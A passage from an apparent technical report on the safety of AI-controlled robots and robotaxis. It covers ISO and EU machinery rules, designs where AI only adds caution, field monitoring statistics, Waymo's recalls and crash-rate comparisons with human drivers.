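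ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing standards and class II with additional methods, but nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. A small network with a few well-understood inputs might fall into class I or II, while a general VLM probably belongs in class III. The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that engineers have isolated from that function. It contains no requirements to comply with. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and examples, but as a technical specification it ranks below a full international standard.

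Humanoids need a further standard because cutting the power, the usual way to make a robot safe, makes them fall over. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to start working outside barriers within 18 months of October 2026 and judged the standards for them far from ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and had already found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

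Even the general rules for guarding machines are in dispute. ISO is revising ISO 12100, the basic standard for risk assessment, and its draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, as they would be for a robot that hands people cups. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected in April 2026 that the draft appears to conflict with EU law, which requires physical barriers. The experts agreed that the draft should align better with the law, though some argued that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution.

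### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A correction published in July 2023 moved the date from 14 January (IBF Solutions, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). The Regulation covers most robots but generally leaves road vehicles and aircraft to separate laws.

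Under the Regulation, software can be a safety component. A safety function serves a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess before sale. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in. For lower-risk categories, manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply suitable official standards. The two machine-learning categories will need independent assessment even if standards improve, unless the Commission moves them to the lower-risk list.

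The Regulation gives grounds for such a move. A category with serious inherent risk belongs on the stricter list if, for example, suitable standards are lacking or methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions currently fit learned safety components well. If standards and test methods improved enough, the case for compulsory outside assessment would weaken.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) argues that the phrase covers a network that learned before sale and then stays fixed, because its behaviour still comes from learning. This reading would include nearly every monitor and filter in the earlier sections, and Intertek, which sells certification, would gain from it. The phrase could also be read more narrowly, since "self-evolving" suggests a machine that keeps changing itself. The Commission is preparing an official guide, but its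 drafting group had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The official guide will not be legally binding. A manufacturer would be prudent to plan for outside assessment, because discovering late that it is compulsory could delay a launch by months.

Several of the technical requirements affect how engineers design a safeguard:

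- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on safety-related decisions made by software, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year. Records like those Or proposes would be a good start.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard. A monitor that raises its own alarm threshold after a run of false alarms could break this rule.
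- An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A stop that throws soup over a child would be hard to defend.

In July 2026, the EU changed its rules so that the detailed requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, no longer apply directly to machinery (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months after January 2027, manufacturers will therefore have to meet the requirements listed above but not the more detailed ones on AI.

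The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which will help determine which machines the new requirements cover. An AI system intended only for convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function just because it is inside a machine, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A model that chooses the quickest route to the kitchen would probably not qualify, while one that decides when to release a cup of scalding coffee probably would.

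Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the decision to move machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules, because workers can die if an AI system that protects them fails. But the amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, whose own rules for such products would also have started in August 2028. Whether workers lose protection therefore depends mainly on what the Commission writes.

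In the meantime, standards are of limited help. In April 2026, the European Commission's expert group heard that a review of about 670 machinery standards was nearly complete. It was also told that the Commission would restrict the standards' use where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but a machine with a learned safety function may need a supplementary assessment of the AI.

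### The dispute over AI as a safety function

Some engineers think a learned model should never be responsible for protecting people. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman calls for safety systems independent of the AI that navigates a robot. The best argument for this is that engineers can prove what a simple safety system does. A laser scanner measures distance, its makers can list the ways it may fail, and it behaves the same after every update to the robot's policy. A learned detector would need millions of hours of testing to justify a similar claim, and more after retraining.

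But a simple layer protects people only from hazards it can measure. Many mobile robots carry a scanner that covers a flat slice of the room near ankle height, so it can miss someone leaning over from a chair, and it can't detect whether someone is asleep. With gentle braking, the coffee robot needs about 2 m to stop before it reaches a walking person. Enforcing this distance at all times would prevent every handover, but if the robot is allowed closer, another safeguard has to address the risk of scalding.

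Nvidia is among the companies building AI perception into robot safety systems. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes a package of hardware, software and testing services announced in June 2026. It includes the IGX Thor computer, which has built-in safety features, a link that brings in sensor data, and an operating system for safety-related software. Add-on applications can extend a robot's view with external cameras and use AI agents to adjust its behaviour. In a care home, for example, a ceiling camera could detect a resident in a wheelchair around a corner before the robot got there.

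The best argument for this approach is that some injuries can be prevented only if the robot can interpret the scene. Erikk Cass of iMerit, whom Koetsier quotes, argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. A system that recognises people at a distance can slow the robot long before a scanner would force it to stop. If such a system reduces injuries, rejecting it because nobody can prove that it is nearly perfect could leave more people injured. The evidence that it reduces injuries has to come from tests like those described above.

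Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory, accredited by a US board, that helps companies prepare for certification by firms such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent to inspect, but not how many people a particular detector misses. The external cameras could reduce the shared-camera problem, though less if the same model interprets all the images.

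Companies on all sides of this dispute have commercial interests in it. Nvidia sells the computers that Halos uses. Agility Robotics, the first Halos user, wants to sell humanoids that can work without barriers, and iMerit sells data services to companies that train AI. Makers of certified scanners and safety controllers benefit from a rule that accepts only conventional devices for safety use. Certification firms earn fees under either approach and may earn more if the assessment is complicated. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give published test results more weight than announcements.

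### Letting AI only add caution

A common compromise gives a certified layer the final say and lets AI restrict the machine further. For speed, the rule is

$$v_{\text{limit}} = \min\big(v_{\text{certified}},\ v_{\text{AI}}\big).$$

Suppose the certified layer limits the robot to 1.0 m/s when nobody is near. If a VLM detects a wet floor, it can lower the limit to 0.3 m/s. If it misses the wet floor or outputs 5 m/s by mistake, the limit stays at 1.0 m/s. The model's errors can't raise the robot's speed above the certified limit, so engineers can update the model without repeating the safety case for the certified layer.

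The arrangement works only as long as the certified limit is safe without the AI. After a year of good results, an owner might ask engineers to raise the certified limit to 1.5 m/s because the VLM nearly always slows the robot when necessary. Safety would then depend on the VLM, which would make it a safety function even if it isn't documented as one. Safety also depends on the VLM from the start for any hazard the certified layer can't detect, such as a sleeping resident.

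Caution is also harder to define than speed, because stopping is not always safe. For example, a robot that stops in a doorway may block an evacuation. The certified layer therefore has to limit how abruptly and where the AI can stop the machine. Staff may also switch the AI off if its needless interventions force them to rescue a stalled robot several times a day.

The rule also excludes some useful designs, such as a robot that treats every cup as full until a VLM confirms that it is empty. That design lets the VLM relax a limit, so one wrong answer could lead to a spill. Engineers can instead use a simpler measurement, such as a certified force sensor in the wrist that confirms from the cup's weight that it is empty before the robot speeds up.

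## Watching machines in service and what their records show

Even a carefully tested machine will meet situations in service that its tests did not include. A care home may buy a new kind of cup, or a resident may start using a walking frame. Engineers therefore collect records from every machine, search them for signs of danger, and correct faults before anyone is injured. With enough records, they can also find out whether a safeguard reduces injuries, which they cannot learn from laboratory scores.

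### Near misses and rare events

Injuries are too rare for engineers to rely on them alone. If one coffee delivery in 10,000 ends with a scald, a home making 200 deliveries a day would have a scald about every 50 days, and it could take a year or more to notice that an update had doubled the rate. Near misses are more frequent. If a full cup tilts too far near a person in one delivery in 100, the home would record about 60 such events a month, and a rise to 120 would be obvious within weeks. Near misses help only with injuries that share their cause, so counting tilted cups would not reveal a gripper that opens too early.

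The robot should save the sensor data from a few seconds before and after each alarm, filter correction, fallback and human takeover. It should also save data from a random sample of uneventful deliveries, because hazards the monitor missed won't have triggered an alarm.

There are too many of these recordings for people to watch, so engineers use models to search them. This is easier than live monitoring because the model can be larger and slower, and it can use what happened next as evidence. If 20 of 10,000 deliveries were dangerous, and the model flagged 16 of them along with 100 harmless ones, staff would watch 116 clips instead of 10,000.

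The four it missed are much harder to find. If staff checked 500 of the unflagged recordings at random, they would probably find none of the four. They could then conclude only that at most about 0.6% of unflagged deliveries, or 59, were dangerous.

A second source of reports gives a better estimate. Suppose residents and carers complained about 10 of the dangerous deliveries, and the model had flagged 8 of those 10. That suggests it catches about 80% of dangerous deliveries, so the total is about

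$$\frac{16 \times 10}{8} = 20.$$

The estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the deliveries people complain about are no easier for the model to detect than the rest, but an obvious spill is easier for both people and the model to detect.

Engineers should compare these counts by site, month and software version to detect drift, which can come from a changed building or an outdated alarm threshold. Before releasing an update, they can test it by rerunning past incidents in a simulator. They can then install the update on a small share of the machines while the others keep the old version, so that a busy week affects both groups equally.

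Suppose 50 robots get the update and each makes 40 deliveries a day. At the old rate they would have about 20 near misses a day, so a doubling would show up within days. But a fault that occurs once in a million deliveries would take an average of 500 days to appear. A staged release limits how many machines a bad update reaches, but it can't rule out rare faults.

### Waymo's automated critic

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses AI models to review its cars' driving. The details come from the company's own descriptions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these models the Critic. Large "teacher" models learn to judge driving, then train smaller "student" models that are cheap enough to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo describes this cycle:

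1. The critic searches driving logs and flags poor behaviour.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those events and uses them to train the driving model.
3. The new version drives in a simulator, where the critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the critic checks the millions of miles the cars drive each week, plus tens of billions of simulated miles, for problems ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Riders and local communities also report problems. People take part in the final decision. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a steering committee and a safety board that check the remaining risk against targets set in advance.

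Neither account of the critic gives the share of dangerous driving it catches. Waymo argues that a strong critic keeps the driving model from "grading its own homework", but the driving model, the simulator and the critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they may share its blind spots. Reports from people outside the company are valuable partly because they don't depend on that model.

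### Faults that reached the road

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the remedy was a software update (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

Waymo said all the cars had the update by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating the remedy a year later because most of the reported incidents happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

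These counts show that the problem continued after the update, but not whether the rate fell. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). They drove roughly 100 million more in the next six months. With so much extra driving, most incidents could have come after the update even if the cars had become safer per mile. It is also unclear whether the critic missed the incidents or flagged them and the remedy failed.

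In November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over places where people direct traffic by hand. California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways a few days earlier. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 recalled cars, while another report gives 3,871.

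Three months before the recalls, Waymo had used a police officer's hand signals as its example of what a VLM helps its cars interpret. The company also says that a separate safety system on each car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That check may not have rejected the path if the car's perception system had not registered that the lane was closed.

### Emergency braking, with and without

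The best field evidence on a single safeguard is for automatic emergency braking, because millions of cars have it and millions of similar cars don't. The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and NHTSA. The US Department of Transportation funds it, and the nonprofit MITRE does the analysis. Carmakers supply the equipment data and help make decisions about the research, so the studies are not fully independent, but the crash data come from police reports.

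PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 and crashes in 16 states. Researchers could not simply count crashes, because some cars travel further or on busier roads than others. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates exposure from control crashes that the feature should not affect, such as being hit from behind:

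$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{R_e / C_e}{R_u / C_u}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of crashes of the type the feature is meant to prevent, and $C$ is the number of control crashes. The subscript $e$ marks cars with the feature, and $u$ marks cars without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 control crashes. If the cars without the feature rear-ended another car 1,000 times and the cars with it did so 509 times, the reduction would be 49.1%, the same percentage the study found.

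| Feature | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction, all such crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Running into the car ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist head-on | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
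| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

The figure for pedestrian braking is surprisingly low. One possible reason is that the system has less time to react, since a pedestrian may step out from behind a van, while a car ahead is usually in view for many seconds. The estimate is also less certain because there were far fewer pedestrian crashes.

Two findings support the result for ordinary emergency braking. Its effect rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology, as we would expect if the braking itself prevents crashes. NHTSA's *PARTS* also reports a check based on the distance each car had travelled, which gave a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% from the usual method. This agreement makes it less likely that the control crashes distorted the estimate.

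The researchers knew which cars had the feature but not whether it was switched on. If drivers had turned it off in a tenth of the equipped cars, an overall reduction of 49% would mean that the systems left on prevented about 55%. The lower figure is the useful one for a carmaker deciding whether to fit the system, because some drivers will always turn it off.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for conditions in which automatic emergency braking may help less. Among 495,253 rear-end crashes, cars with the system were over-represented when the driver was older, the road was curved or the surface was wintry. Cars with pedestrian braking were over-represented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. These are associations, and the study did not measure how much less the systems helped.

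The effect of a wintry surface is the easiest of these to explain, because it lengthens the braking distance. A car braking fully from 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop on a dry road and about 49 m if the tyres have two sevenths of the grip. A system that detects the danger 20 m away can therefore prevent a crash on the dry road but not on the slippery one, however accurate its detector is.

Weather also affects detection. In a track test by the motoring organisation AAA, cars with emergency braking drove at 35 mph towards a stopped car in simulated rain and hit it 33% of the time, according to FenderBender's *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather*. The test is several years old, so newer systems may do better.

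### Robotaxis and human drivers

A robotaxi study compares a whole service with human drivers. Waymo's results depend on its driving model, sensors, maps, remote staff and choice of roads, so they can't show how many crashes the critic or the onboard path check prevents.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than among human drivers.

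Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, based on three such crashes compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. With a count that small, chance variation alone gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction, assuming the benchmark is right.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard,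 including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo staff, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Waymo's own website | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| IIHS, independent | 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%) |
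| IIHS, independent | 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% |
| Insurer Swiss Re with Waymo | 25 million | Injury claims | 92%, or 90% against the newest cars |

The IIHS result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in the places studied. However, it relies on crash reports and mileage data that Waymo supplied. The researchers also made subjective judgments about which crashes to include, although they counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis.

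The advantage varies greatly by type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The study included only three crashes with cyclists. The estimated rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo reports 9 cyclist injury crashes over more than five times as many miles as the study covered, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts.

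### Choosing the benchmark

Most of the disagreement about Waymo's safety is over the human crash rate used for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human benchmark of 6.71, a reduction of 90%. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark.

Waymo's benchmark is higher than the IIHS benchmark partly because it uses human crash rates from the parts of the city where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to be dense and more dangerous. It also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places that Waymo did not serve during the study. Waymo's benchmark matches its own driving more closely but requires more modelling. Waymo's advantage is smaller against the IIHS benchmark, but its crash rate would still be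 47% below that benchmark.

The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver in some simulated tests. It can't do the same with crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The insurance comparison partly addresses the concern that robotaxis do better only because they are newer cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

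Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and a crash is less likely to injure anyone when fewer people are present. This probably explains only part of the difference in injuries, since Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and airbags can inflate whether or not a car has passengers.

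Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says they need to cover a billion miles first. At the US average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

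A less favourable report, by Impact NYC, found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects the finding. The comparison with professional drivers is reasonable, but a rate based on a handful of serious crashes can change greatly if analysts reclassify one or two of them.

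Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study does not count cars that block emergency vehicles or pass school buses. If a robotaxi passes a stopped bus when no child is crossing, the crash data don't record it. The published comparisons also exclude freeways, where the closed-lane fault occurred. Waymo can therefore have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still need recalls.

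Streetsblog also objects that robotaxis add traffic by driving around empty. The extra miles could reduce the safety benefit, but because their injury crash rate is 82% lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace before total injury crashes rose.

None of these results applies to other robotaxi companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. This can show that a company has an unusually large share of one kind of crash, but not whether it crashes often.

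### Making the same comparison for robots

Researchers can study safety features in cars because police record crashes in a fairly standard way, carmakers know which cars have each feature, and governments estimate how far people drive. Owners of warehouse robots, hospital delivery robots and drones would have to collect equivalent data to judge the safeguards on their machines.

Incident rates for robots need a measure of exposure, like mileage for cars. Total operating hours can mislead, because a robot that works alone at night can't injure anyone. For a warehouse or hospital robot, hours spent within a few metres of people would be a better measure. A drone operator should count flights as well as hours, since some hazards arise mainly at take-off and landing. The records should also include whether the safeguard was switched on, information that the emergency braking studies lacked.

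Incident reports need shared definitions. If one hospital reports every bump and another reports only injuries that need treatment, the hospital that reports more carefully will look more dangerous. IIHS met this problem when it compared robotaxis with human drivers. The EU's requirement to record data on safety-related decisions by software will help with individual machines, but owners can pool the results only if they count the same events.

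The comparison also needs a baseline. Carers sometimes spill drinks on residents too, so their spill rate could be the baseline for judging whether the coffee robot is safer than the present arrangement. To find out whether the monitor helps, the owner would instead compare robots with and without it.

A simple before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the benefit, because owners often install a safeguard after an unusually bad year, and injuries would probably have fallen anyway. Suppose ten warehouses install AI-based person detection and their injuries fall from 40 a year to 28, a drop of 30%. Ten similar warehouses without it fall from 40 to 34 over the same period, with robot hours unchanged in both groups. The estimated effect of the detection is then

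$$1 - \frac{28/40}{34/40} \approx 18\%.$$

With counts this small, the true effect could be anything from a 58% reduction to a 60% increase. The owner would need more sites, more years or a good measure of near misses to settle the question.

An owner who already believes that a safeguard works may not want to withhold it from half the sites. The owner can instead install it at every site, in random order. Each month, engineers can compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. The waiting sites can run the monitor in recording-only mode so engineers can see which injuries it might have prevented.
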